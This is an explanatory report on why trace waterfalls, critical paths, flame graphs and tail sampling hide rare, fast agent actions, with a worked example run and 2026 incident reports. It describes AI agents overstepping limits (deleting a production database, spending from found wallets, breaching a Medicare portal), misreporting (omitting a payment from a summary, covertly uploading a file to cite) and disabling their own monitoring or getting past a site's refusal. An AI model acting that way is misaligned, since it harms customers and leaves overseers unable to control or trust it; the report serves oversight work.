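The critical path determines only when the run finishes, and the steps that cause a wrong result can be quite different. In the example run, the agent lost the volume because of the listing, the inference and the deletion, which took 10 of the 200 seconds, and because it never did a look-up. The leaked log came from a step off the critical path, and the tests contributed to neither failure.

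The step that causes a delay can be missing from the critical path. Eaton and colleagues describe a step that holds a resource other steps need. The waiting steps appear on the critical path, but the step holding the resource doesn't.

This becomes more serious when a tool discards the rest of the trace. Google's system keeps only the critical path of each request it samples, which reduces tracing overhead by orders of magnitude. If a company used the same method on its agents, it would have no record of the post in the example run. Uber trained an anomaly detector on critical paths alone and reduced false alarms by up to half compared with an earlier detector that used whole traces. That helps in finding slow services, but such a detector would have no data about the post.

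Ro and colleagues identify the steps that lead to wrong results without using step durations. They replace a step's instructions, context or output with a faulty version, rerun everything after it, and measure how much the final accuracy changes. Across more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs, faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Steps that combined several inputs were also more vulnerable.

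This is closer to what a reviewer wants, but it measures only damage to the final answer. In the example run, the deletion comes in the middle, and the final report might still read well. The score would also need to count what the agent did to the disks.

The path-finding algorithm would also work with weights other than time. In *Spanergy* (2026), a study of energy use in networked services, the slowest path and the one that uses the most energy go through different services in the same trace. If a team weighted each step by the harm it might do, the heaviest path in the example run would go through the deletion and the post and leave out the tests. Someone would have to assign those weights first, and the look-up would still be missing.

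### Agents that work in sequence and in parallel

When one agent works step by step, each step waits for the previous one, so nearly every step is on the critical path. In the example run, the path covers 200 of the 201.5 seconds of work. Highlighting it adds almost nothing to what a reviewer can already see in the waterfall.

Engineers can still use the path to see where the time goes, which is often to tools. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined ten agent applications and found that work other than running the language model dominated the path in half of them. In the system described in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026), a Google search and the browsing that followed took about 80 seconds on average, while a model call took about 3. The reasoning that a reviewer most needs to examine may therefore make up very little of the path.

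When a main agent gives tasks to sub-agents that work in parallel, it has to wait for the slowest one. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, measures such runs in critical steps, which are the main agent's steps plus those of the longest-running sub-agent in each parallel group. Suppose the main agent takes 10 steps and launches three parallel sub-agents that take 40, 12 and 9 steps. The run has 71 steps, of which 50 are critical. A reviewer who followed the highlighting would not look at the other 21, which could include anything.

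Critical-path highlighting leaves out a larger share of the steps as the number of sub-agents grows. A later version, Kimi K2.6, can coordinate up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). If 300 sub-agents split 4,000 steps equally and all worked at once, the critical path would include only 13 or 14 of them.

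Most recent work on critical paths in agent runs aims to make agents faster. *EffGen* (2026) builds critical-path analysis into a framework for running agents and prioritises the steps on that path for optimisation. *Optimize Once, Execute Fast* (2026) edits the plan of a multi-agent workflow to shorten its critical path, using a learned evaluator to protect task performance.

In *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026) train a system to choose which agents to run, and penalise it most for time spent on the critical path. They warn that optimising for speed alone can make answers worse, so they also require average accuracy to stay above a minimum. On grade-school maths problems, their system took 11.7 seconds per question, while an earlier system took 48.1 seconds and was about as accurate.

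An average is enough for maths problems, where every wrong answer is equally bad. It gives less protection when a check prevents one disaster in ten thousand runs, because training could remove the check without noticeably lowering the average.

Speed and care don't always conflict. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained research agents in which sub-agents report back to a main agent. Because a successful run can contain misleading reports, an AI judge graded each report on its evidence during training, without seeing the main agent's final answer. Harmful reports earned no credit for the team's success. Accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, was 2.49 percentage points higher than with training in which every agent shared the credit, and the number of critical steps was 24.5% lower.

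Wu and colleagues did not reward speed. They tentatively suggest that the path got shorter because the main agent doesn't have to search again when reports are reliable. If they are right, better evidence shortened the path, and a reviewer can't treat a short path as a sign that the agents skipped their checks.

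## Flame graphs: many runs merged by call path

A waterfall or a critical path describes one run. A flame graph can show 1,000 runs of the same job in one picture by merging all steps that have the same name and the same callers.

### Why the picture has no time axis

Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer, invented flame graphs to find out why a MySQL database was using more processor time than expected. In *CPU Flame Graphs*, he describes how a profiler recorded the database's call stack 997 times a second for a minute. A call stack lists the functions active at one moment, each called by the one before it. The output ran to 591,622 lines and contained 27,053 different stacks. The two most common stacks accounted for less than 3% of the samples, so reading them explained almost nothing. When Gregg drew the same data as a flame graph, he saw that most of the time went to a function that joins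 tables, which led to a fix.

Gregg's first attempt had a time axis. *Flame Graphs*, his website for the method, explains why he gave it up. Recording every function call disturbed the program he was measuring, and the picture was too dense to read once it covered more than a few seconds. He switched to sampling, which leaves gaps, so he no longer knew the order of the calls. He then removed the time axis and rearranged the samples to merge as many as possible. He released the tool in December 2011.

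Agent traces don't have those gaps, because the software records when each step started. Merging agent runs therefore discards the order of the steps, which was already missing from Gregg's data.

### How the merging works

The construction has five steps:

1. Collect the stacks, either by sampling a program or by reading the parent links in a set of traces.
2. Write each stack as one line of text, with the names separated by semicolons and a number at the end. The number can be a count of samples, seconds, tokens or anything else that adds up.
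3. Sort the lines alphabetically, which puts stacks that begin the same way next to each other.
4. Merge neighbouring boxes that have the same name and the same ancestors.
5. Draw each box on top of its caller, with a width proportional to its total. Some tools draw the graph upside down and call it an icicle graph.

The width rule resembles the one for a waterfall, with a total in place of a single duration:

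box width = (sum of the numbers for all stacks that pass through the box ÷ sum of all the numbers) × width of the graph

For the example run, measured in seconds and with shortened tool names, the sorted lines are:

```
invoke_agent;chat 49.0
invoke_agent;delete_volume 0.2
invoke_agent;list_volumes 0.8
invoke_agent;post_log 1.5
invoke_agent;run_tests 150.0
```

The eight steps have become five lines because all four model calls share the name `chat`. Their combined box covers 49 seconds, of which the mistaken inference took 9. The rest went to the plan, the reading of the log and the final report. Boxes are sorted alphabetically, so the deletion appears to the left of the listing, although the agent listed the volumes first. Adding another 999 runs would change the totals but add no boxes if the agent took the same kinds of steps.

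A wide box can mean that a step is slow or that it happens often. Gregg points out that a processor flame graph can't distinguish the two, because sampling doesn't count calls. Agent traces include the number of calls, so a team can draw a second graph in which width shows that number.

### Flame graph or flame chart?

A flame chart looks like a flame graph but puts time on the horizontal axis. Gregg traces it to Chrome's developer tools, whose makers took the idea from flame graphs. *Flame Charts* (2025), by Polar Signals, a company that sells profiling software, describes the two as complementary, with the graph used to find hotspots and the chart to recover the order of events.

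Many tools mix up the names "flame graph" and "flame chart". Dash0's *Visualize the Full Trace* describes a "Flame graph" whose horizontal axis is absolute time in milliseconds. Datadog's *Trace View* describes a "Flame Graph" of an individual trace, and its guide *What is a Flame Graph?* distinguishes "profiling" flame graphs from "tracing" ones. Android Studio reverses the names, and its "Flame Chart" merges identical call stacks and has no timeline, according to Android Developers' *Flame Chart*.

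A reviewer should therefore check the axis before drawing conclusions about order. In a flame chart of the example run, the four model calls would be separate boxes, with the tests between the second and third. A single `chat` box means the software has merged the calls, so its position doesn't show when they ran.

Gregg notes that a single flame chart can't sensibly show a program with many threads running at once, while a flame graph can. A flame chart of an agent run with 300 parallel sub-agents would have the same problem.

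### Tokens and money as the width

Several tools for language models use width to show the number of tokens, which largely determines what a call costs. The open-source tool llmprof graphs a single request. According to its guide, *Context flame graph*, the top row shows everything sent to the model, and the rows below divide it into the system prompt, tool definitions, conversation history and user input, with the largest first. Hovering over a box shows its tokens, share and cost, and a strip above the graph shows how much of the cost was avoidable.

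*Where Your LLM Tokens Actually Go*, by the tool's developer, luthrag, gives an example from a coding agent. The two widest boxes are tool definitions and history, which include a 2,300-token definition of a browser tool the agent never calls and a file pasted in three times. The user's question is "the sliver on the right".

That helps someone trying to cut a bill, but the sliver may contain the limits on what the agent is allowed to do. In the example run, the words that restrict the agent to the staging server would be a tiny part of the request. The list of waste could also mislead a reviewer. If the agent had a tool for looking up a volume's owner and never called it, llmprof would list the tool's definition as something to remove, while a reviewer would want to know why the agent hadn't used the tool.

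Coding Agent Visualizer's *See what your coding agent actually did* describes a "token-cost flame" for a whole session, in which width shows the number of tokens and depth shows call nesting. According to the page, a token-heavy turn or sub-agent "pops out instantly". A deletion command would not stand out, because it takes only a few tokens. The tool also has a waterfall, a readable transcript and a map of the files the agent touched.

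Those two tools draw one request or one session. Merging agent runs is harder than merging runs of an ordinary program, because agents pursue the same goal with different prompts and commands, with no shared function name to merge them by. *AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to read each run, mark where the work changes, and give each stretch a short name such as "diagnose authentication". Stretches with the same name then merge across runs. On 405 runs that people had already divided into stages, the grouping scored 0.764 for agreement with the human divisions, where 1 is perfect.

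One merged graph combined three failed attempts at the same deployment task, which together had 489 operations and 4.6 million tokens. "Diagnose authentication" took up 21% of the operations, 37% of the time and 46% of the tokens. In all three runs, the agents kept trying variations on a connection without fixing the credentials. A merged graph is good at revealing a struggle like this because it uses a lot of time and tokens and happens repeatedly.

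### A thousand runs, three deletions

The deletion in the example run has neither property. Suppose the agent does the job 1,000 times and deletes a volume that isn't its own in three of them. The other 997 runs have the same seven steps without the deletion. The boxes on a graph 1,000 pixels wide are as follows.

| Box | Total time (s) | Width by time (pixels) | Calls | Width by calls (pixels) |
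|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| `chat` | 49,000 | 243.4 | 4,000 | 571.2 |
| `delete_volume` | 0.6 | 0.003 | 3 | 0.4 |
| `list_volumes` | 800 | 4.0 | 1,000 | 142.8 |
| `post_log` | 1,500 | 7.5 | 1,000 | 142.8 |
| `run_tests` | 150,000 | 745.2 | 1,000 | 142.8 |

The deletion was a pixel wide in the waterfall of one run, but is only three thousandths of a pixel wide in the flame graph. Sizing boxes by number of calls instead of duration makes its box more than a hundred times wider, but still narrower than a pixel, because it represents only 3 of 7,003 calls.

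The unauthorised post to an outside site is much easier to see. Every run includes it, so in the graph of calls its box is as wide as the one for the tests and easily fits its name. Flame graphs can therefore reveal misconduct that has become routine, although a reviewer might mistake a box that wide for a normal part of the job.

Drawing software often omits very thin boxes. Gregg's *flamegraph.pl* (2011), the original script, leaves out any box narrower than 0.1 pixels unless the user changes the setting. Its default image has 1,180 pixels of usable width, so in the version by time, the deletion's box would be about 0.0035 pixels wide and would not be drawn. It would appear only if the agent deleted a volume in at least 86 of the 1,000 runs. In the version by calls, the box would be half a pixel wide, so the script would draw it, but without a label, because it adds one only if there is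 room for three characters, or about 21 pixels.

This causes trouble even in ordinary performance work. In 2017, engineers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, raised the minimum width to keep the image files small and fast to draw. One of them later complained that the setting increasingly cut off "the interesting bits", so engineers could no longer see what was taking up the time.

### What the merged picture leaves out

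Making the deletion's box wide enough to see would solve only part of the problem, because a flame graph, like CRISP's merged paths, doesn't preserve the order of the steps. If some runs included a `look_up_owner` step, its box would be to the right of `delete_volume` whether the agent looked up the owner before deleting the volume, afterwards, or in a different run.

Merging calls by path also discards their arguments. If an agent uses the same deletion tool on 500 scratch files and one customer database, all 501 calls go into one box. Tools that run arbitrary commands make this worse. In the deployment runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, 102 of the 105 authentication operations had only the label `run`, which they shared with 97 unrelated operations.

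A reviewer also cannot tell which run a step came from. The graph would look the same whether the three deletions came from three runs or from a single run that deleted three volumes.

Adding detail to the names restores some of this. The documentation for *agentpprof*, Zheng and colleagues' program, describes stacks that include the tool, the command, its effect, the kind of target and the status. For privacy, the program puts file paths outside the chosen project into groups marked "external". A reviewer could learn that an agent had deleted something outside its project, but not exactly what it had deleted. That is still a valuable warning.

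More detailed names also reduce merging. If a team put each run's identifier at the base of its stack, a graph of 1,000 runs would have 1,000 separate stacks, each little more than a pixel wide. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by storing the identifier as a label on the data instead of drawing it as a box. The runs still merge, and a reviewer can look up which runs contributed to a box.

### Searching, filtering and changing the measure

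In Gregg's version of the flame graph, clicking a box widens it to fill the screen, and searching for a name colours the matching boxes magenta and shows their combined share. In the graph of calls, a search for "delete" would colour a sliver half a pixel wide and report a match of 0.0%, because the script rounds to one decimal place. In the graph of time, the search would find nothing, because it covers only the boxes the script has drawn. From either result, a reviewer could easily conclude that the agent had never deleted anything.

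Filtering the text file before drawing the graph is safer, because the file still has every stack. If a reviewer keeps only the lines that contain "delete", the three deletions fill the graph's whole width. This works even for rare or quick actions, but the reviewer has to know what to look for, and the graph still doesn't show the order of the deletions or which run each came from.

Reversing the merge helps when one kind of step is scattered across many callers. Gregg gives an example from Netflix, where a new operating system version was using far too much processor time. The graph was covered in thin strands that couldn't merge because each was on top of different code. When Gregg merged the stacks from the top down, the strands combined into two towers that made up 55% of all samples. If 300 sub-agents each deleted one file, a reversed graph would combine the deletions.

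Changing what the width measures can help more than any of these. The *agentpprof* program can draw graphs in which width is the number of files touched or network contacts made. If the tests in the 1,000 runs contacted no outside sites, the site that received the logs would take up the full width of the network graph. A team has to choose the measure before it sees the problem, but a reviewer cares much more about files and network contacts than about seconds.

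Zheng and colleagues also tested whether merged profiles help a reader find faulty steps. They had a language model, Grok 4.5, rank suspect steps in 220 runs, and scored its rankings against faults that people had marked. A score of 1 would mean that the faulty steps always came first. The model scored 0.502 when it read the full traces. When it used the profile to choose at most five groups of steps to open, it scored 0.455 and read 53% of the text. The experiment didn't test whether people would do as well.

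### Comparing two groups of runs

A differential flame graph shows what changed between two sets of stacks. In *Differential Flame Graphs*, Gregg (2014) draws the second set normally, then colours each box red if its count rose from the first set and blue if it fell. Larger changes get stronger colours. If the sets differ in size, the user can scale the first to match the second.

Suppose a team updates its agent and compares the 1,000 runs above with 1,000 runs from before the update, none of which included a deletion. In a graph that counts calls, `delete_volume` would be the brightest red box if nothing else had changed. If the new version also listed volumes 100 more times, the `delete_volume` box would be pale pink. In both cases, it would be less than half a pixel wide.

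A step that occurs only in the first set is harder to find, because the widths come from the second set and the step has no box to colour blue. If the old agent looked up each volume's owner and the new one didn't, the graph wouldn't show the look-up. Gregg suggests drawing a second graph with the widths from the first set. Netflix's internal tool instead displays the percentage of the profile that has disappeared, which users can click to see the missing steps. Few people would click on it for a half-second look-up in a 200-second run, which would appear as about 0.2%.

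Sentry's *Differential Flamegraphs* explains that the company's monitoring software automatically draws one of these comparisons whenever it detects that a function's performance has worsened. A new action that takes a fifth of a second probably wouldn't trigger a comparison.

Zheng and colleagues used a differential flame graph to compare failed and successful runs by web agents. Of the 440 runs, 238 had failed. Each box's width combines both groups, so steps found in only one group still appear. The failed runs spent 44.6% of their steps trying to recover from problems, by repeating searches or retrying pages, compared with 12.0% for the successful runs. The share of steps spent on recovery matched experts' judgements about which agents were stuck in loops much better than chance, but a simple rule based on repetition and errors did equally well. Unlike the rule, the graph also divided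 the recovery steps into types and let readers trace each type back to the runs it came from.

For this comparison, someone first had to sort the runs into failures and successes. In the example, the agent frees disk space, runs the tests and writes a report, so a grader who looked only at the result might well count the three harmful runs as successes.

*Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast* (Anand, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes it easier to try different groupings. The system, Contrast, summarises each trace once and then combines the summaries for whatever group the user selects. In a test on about 50,000 traces from Uber, creating the summaries took 21 minutes and combining them took about three. A reviewer could separate the runs that called `delete_volume` from the rest, compare them, and try another split.

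A summary also preserves more than a flame graph does. It counts each pairing of a step with its parent, so the three deletions would appear as a 3 in a list instead of a bar a fraction of a pixel wide. It keeps each distinct log message under the step that produced it, so a message naming the deleted volume would still be there. It also links to a few representative traces. But the pairings don't record the order of steps that share a parent, so a reviewer would have to open a trace to see whether a look-up came before a deletion.

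Contrast's visual display, SpectroViz, compares one trace with a group. Each type of step has its own row, with time running from left to right. The background is dark where the group's critical paths usually are and white where they rarely go, and SpectroViz draws the chosen trace's critical path over it in red. Rare steps are therefore easier to see, whereas in a flame graph they are harder to see. The deletion would be a short red mark in an almost white row. The post to the outside site wouldn't appear, because it was never on the critical path.

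A second display, Parallax, has a language model compare two groups of traces in writing. In one test, Anand and colleagues made a service in a hotel-booking application fail half the time and retry. Parallax correctly reported the repeated calls, noting 1,007 of them across 584 traces. The other faults they introduced were also widespread, and they didn't test a rare one, such as a fault that occurs in three runs out of a thousand. They had also separated the faulty traces from the healthy ones beforehand. They tested only web services, where the problems were delays and errors rather than actions that succeeded but shouldn't have been taken.

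## Fast, cheap actions with large consequences

Waterfalls, critical paths and flame graphs measure the time, tokens or money a step used, not the harm it can do. An agent usually needs only one short request to another service to delete data, send a message, make a payment, publish a file or change who can use a system. If the service carries out the request, it reports success, even if the agent should not have made it.

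### Why cost and consequence come apart

How long a tool call takes depends on how far the request travels and how much work the receiving computer does before it answers. The consequences depend on what the request refers to, who relies on that, and whether anyone can reverse the change. A $50,000 payment takes no longer than a $5 one because only the number in the request differs. An agent can email 10,000 customers on a list about as quickly as one colleague.

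The span for a permanent deletion could look identical to the span for a reversible one. As Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, used to delete a storage volume immediately and permanently when a program requested it. People who deleted one through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. After an agent deleted a customer's database in April 2026, Railway gave programs the same 48 hours. An agent would still make the same single request, and the 48 hours would fall outside its trace.

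Steps with every combination of cost and consequence are easy to find. Three of these four come from the example run:

| | Small consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | List the volumes (0.8 seconds) | Delete the volume (0.2 seconds) |
| **Long** | Run tests (150 seconds) | Convert a live customer database to a new format (hours) |

### Do harmful steps tend to be shorter?

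A reviewer can't learn anything about harm from the width of a bar if the two are unrelated. But if actions with thinner bars tend to do more harm, the reviewer could learn a lot by starting with the thinnest ones.

There is some reason to expect harmful steps to be short. Precautions take time, so careless consequential actions should be quicker than careful ones. Abdelwahab advises designers to "make the destructive thing slow". But a precaution, such as a look-up or an approval, often appears in the trace as a separate step, so the bar for a deletion, for example, stays just as thin.

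Slow, expensive actions can also have large consequences. A database conversion can run all night and damage every record it touches. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent that was trying to cheat on an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and was active inside its network for days, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found in tests that its agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and plenty of time and tokens to spend on it.

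Those findings concern whole runs, though, and a run that lasts for days can consist of thousands of short steps. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to do damage. Suppose each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, regardless of how long it takes. A run of eight steps would then have a 0.08% chance of including at least one harmful step, and a run of 600 steps would have a 5.8% chance. The cost of a run could therefore help predict its risk even if the length of each step did not.

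Reviewing the thinnest bars first wouldn't help much. In the example run, the thinnest bar is the deletion, but the next-thinnest is the harmless listing. In a run with 600 steps, a reviewer would probably have to check many file reads and directory listings before finding an action like the deletion.

Published incident reports don't show how often short steps cause the damage. The evaluation organisation METR notes in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that public material about an incident often contains very little information, and few reports give the duration of the harmful step. For a single step, it is safer to assume that duration and consequences are unrelated.

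### Four incidents from 2026

The best-documented case resembles the example run. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies, when it ran into a credential mismatch. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how the agent decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, which contained the live database. The agent searched for an access token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

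Crane says the call took nine seconds. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Railway did eventually recover the database, but the agent had no reason to count on that.

In a second case, OpenAI had asked a model in internal training to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and deploy some programs on a test network, which charges fees in a currency with no market value. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* reports that the model failed to get any of this currency from the usual free sources. It then checked 362 wallets that anyone could open with publicly known recovery phrases, chose one with enough funds, and paid from it. Engadget's *An OpenAI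 research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that OpenAI hadn't given the model permission to spend money from an account it had found itself. The model didn't mention the payment in its final summary.

The loss was trivial only because the currency was worthless. An agent that pays with real money may make the same kind of call.

In the third case, an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to find public information about spending on medicines. The agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed internal file names and aggregate statistics that weren't public. The portal held no individual patient records.

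The fourth case is a group of accidents in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted some users' entire home directories, the folders that hold their personal files. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that this happened in "a handful" of cases when users had given the model full access to their computers. The model tried to overwrite a setting for a temporary directory and wiped the home directory by mistake. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, reports that one of three developers who complained of lost data said the damage began after the model had finished the task.

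| Incident | Duration of the harmful action | Answer from the other system | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | 9 seconds | The same as for any authorised script | The founder had contacted Railway within 10 minutes |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Not reported | Success | OpenAI found it 91 days later, in a review of old activity |
| Medicare portal | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI found it about two months later, while looking for misbehaviour |
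| Home directories | Not reported | Not reported | Users complained that their files had gone |

The last column suggests that reviewers are most needed when an agent reads, borrows or publishes something, because people may not notice, whereas they quickly notice when it deletes something they use. The Australian government didn't know about the breach until OpenAI told it on 10 September, and it will investigate why its own systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

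In another OpenAI case, a user asked a model for a source for an answer it had worked out about the sizes of lakes. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the model uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite the file, and didn't tell the user. Agents have also sometimes weakened the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour, as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes.

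OpenAI warns that its reports cover individual cases and don't measure how often its models misbehave. The reports also can't establish what share of harmful actions are short. They do show that a call can succeed without being authorised, and that months can pass before anyone looks at it.

### Which runs survive to be reviewed

A reviewer can examine an old run only if the software saved it. According to Honeycomb's *Ask Miss O11y* (2022), Dapper and other early tracing systems kept only a tiny sample of requests, and engineers usually began with a few of the slowest requests in that sample.

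Those systems decided whether to keep a request when it started, before they could know how it would turn out. A newer method, tail sampling, holds the spans of a trace in memory for a while and then decides. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) documents a widely available version. It has no default policy, so the operator has to choose at least one. These two are particularly relevant:

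- **Latency.** The processor keeps a trace if the time from its earliest start to its latest end is above a threshold. The calculation ignores everything that happened in between.
- **Status code.** The processor keeps a trace if it contains a span with a chosen status, which is usually "Error".

The processor keeps a trace if the trace satisfies at least one policy and the operator hasn't added a rule to drop it. Otherwise, the processor discards it.

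Guides to tail sampling encourage operators to choose which traces to keep by speed and failure. SigNoz's *Tail sampling* has ready-made settings that keep only traces with errors or only slow traces, and notes that the errors-only setting discards every trace without an error. Grafana Labs counts errors and duration among the most important signals, and advises operators to arrange their policies so that random sampling doesn't discard them. This is good advice for a web service, where a fast request without errors is nearly always a good one.

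Choosing which runs to keep by errors and duration works less well for agents. Suppose a team keeps every run that has an error, every run longer than 60 seconds, and a random tenth of the rest. The team asks an agent to free disk space, without running any tests. The agent plans, lists the volumes, guesses which one to delete, deletes the wrong one and writes its report, all in 30 seconds. If no step returns an error, the run has only a one in ten chance of being kept.

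| Run | Length (s) | Error | Chance of being kept |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Deletes the wrong volume, no tests | 30 | No | 10% |
| Waits an hour for a person, who refuses the deletion | About 3,630 | No | 100% |
| Does no harm, but one web search fails | 25 | Yes | 100% |
| The original example run, with tests | 200 | No | 100% |

The team would always keep the run in which a person prevented the deletion, but would usually discard the run in which the deletion went ahead. If the agent deleted the wrong volume in three of these short runs, the team would have a 73% chance of keeping none of them. The team keeps the original example run only because of the tests, which had nothing to do with the harm.

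Even that depends on how long the processor waits, which is 30 seconds by default. Software normally sends a span only when the step has finished. In the example run, the first span would arrive after 12 seconds, so the processor would decide at about 42 seconds, while the tests were still running. The last step to finish before then is the post to the outside site, at 23.5 seconds, so the processor would treat the run as 23.5 seconds long and probably discard it. A test failure at 172 seconds would come too late to affect the decision. Operators can lengthen the wait, but the processor then has to hold more runs in memory.

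Operators can also set a maximum trace size in bytes, and the processor immediately drops any trace that exceeds it. An agent trace that includes all the prompts and outputs can be very large, so a limit meant to protect the system could remove the long runs that have the most for a reviewer to read.

Error policies may work better on real agents than on this invented one, because agents often misbehave after something has blocked them. The PocketOS agent had met a credential mismatch, and the wallet agent had failed to get free currency. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes another OpenAI case, in which a government website refused an agent's request for data on hospital beds and the agent persisted until it found a way around the controls. If the software had recorded these obstacles as errors, an error policy would have kept all three runs. The deletion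 or payment would still have looked normal, but a reviewer would at least have had the run to examine.

A team can also set the processor to keep every trace in which a span has a particular attribute, so it could keep all runs that call a tool named `delete_volume`. OpenTelemetry's example includes an "escape hatch", a flag called `app.force_sample` that a programmer can attach to any span to make the processor keep the whole trace. The software that runs the agent's tools could set this flag before every payment, deletion or change of permissions. These methods work regardless of duration, but only for actions that somebody thought of in advance. An agent that does everything through a shell tool would need a policy that checks the command, which OpenTelemetry doesn't record by default.

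The simplest solution is to keep a record of every run. Many companies have far fewer agent runs than web requests, so they may be able to afford it. OpenAI found the wallet payment after 91 days because it still had a record of the run, including the model's reasoning. It might never have found the payment if it had kept only slow or failed runs.

### Can approvals, permissions and alerts do the job instead?

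A designer of trace views could reply that nobody should rely on them to catch a nine-second deletion. Approval prompts can stop a dangerous action before it happens, permission limits can make it impossible, and alerts can report it immediately. On this view, the waterfall can remain a tool for analyzing speed, and it doesn't matter that the deletion's bar is thin.

This is right about prevention, because a reviewer who opens a trace the next day can't stop anything, however good the display is. Some safeguards work without anyone reading a chart. At PocketOS, a token that could only manage domains would have blocked the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse. Crane also wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

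Alerts come later but can still limit the damage. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes a system that has reviewed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents and flags misbehaviour within 30 minutes. That is 200 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took, so an alert couldn't have prevented the deletion. But it would leave plenty of time to restore the volume within Railway's new 48-hour window.

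All these safeguards depend on someone having anticipated the action. According to the PocketOS agent's own account, its instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, the version-control program, unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the volume with a web request instead. It later acknowledged that the rule should have covered this too, but a filter for dangerous git commands would have let the request through. The token also had more access than its purpose required, though the customer believed it was limited. Crane says that every Railway token had full access, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the process didn't make the choice obvious.

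A safeguard can also fail when it covers the right kind of action, because the person or agent applying it misjudges the particular case. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If it had described the deletion that way when asking for approval, a busy engineer might well have said yes. The deletions of home directories began with a command involving a temporary directory, which people tend to approve without much thought. The wallet agent considered whether its payment was ethical and decided that the funds were abandoned and had no value. If a safeguard had relied on that agent to classify its own actions, the agent would have classed the payment as harmless.

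Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention. They also argue that agents act faster than people can meaningfully review. A team can reduce the number of prompts by asking for approval only when an action is dangerous, but then it again has to classify which actions are dangerous.

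Users sometimes switch safeguards off, as those who gave GPT-5.6 full access did, and safeguards sometimes fail. Crane cites a bug that Cursor, the maker of the PocketOS agent, acknowledged in December 2025. Cursor's planning mode was supposed to prevent changes, but an agent deleted files after the user had typed an instruction not to run anything. Railway says its built-in agent presents destructive operations for review before carrying them out. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, an unverified complaint on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo reports asking that agent to analyse a connection error and finding that it had deleted the disk with the data. The user doesn't say whether the agent had asked for approval.

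When a safeguard has failed, someone has to find out what the agent did, and an alert only starts that work. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool warned OpenAI about suspicious activity on 27 June, before the July break-in at Hugging Face, but that the company failed to act on several such signs. Automated graders can also miss misconduct. In the hospital-bed case, another AI model marked some of the agent's answers as correct and did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained the data.

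So people still have to review runs afterward, and they need a record of what each action affected and who permitted it. In the wallet case, the important evidence was in the text. The model's reasoning covered whether it could use someone else's funds, but its final summary omitted the payment. A reviewer could find the problem by comparing the two, without knowing how long the transaction took.

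## Skipped checks and reasoning errors

In the example run, the agent skipped the look-up that should have come before the deletion. The look-up has no bar, because software creates a span when a step starts. The deletion has a bar, even if it is only a pixel wide. The mistaken inference has a bar of ordinary width and no error marker. A reviewer therefore has to notice the missing look-up without a span to open, and has to read the text of a normal-looking span to find the mistaken inference.

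### Why a missing check is hard to notice

The waterfall has no gap where the look-up should be, because the inference starts as soon as the listing ends and the deletion starts as soon as the inference ends. A reviewer can notice the missing look-up only if they already know that an agent should find out who uses a volume before deleting it.

People notice absent things less readily than present ones. In *Search Asymmetry* (1985), Treisman and Souther asked people to find the odd shape in a display. The number of plain circles had almost no effect on how quickly people found a circle with a line through it, but finding a plain circle among circles with lines took longer with each circle added.

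*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes experiments in which people saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Some copies left out whole branches, such as ignition faults. People with these copies should have added the full probability of the missing causes to "other problems", but they added much less. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, so experience alone may not be enough for a reviewer to notice a missing row in a trace.

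Language models have similar trouble. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a separate model read the first part of a coding agent's run and judge whether the run had already failed beyond recovery. The model caught 3% of the failures in which the agent had ignored a requirement when it was given only the name of the task, and 22% when it was also given the main requirements.

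### Comparing a run with the steps it should contain

Software can find skipped steps through conformance checking, a technique from business process analysis. It compares the log of a process with a description of how the process should go, and reports steps that are missing, extra or out of order.

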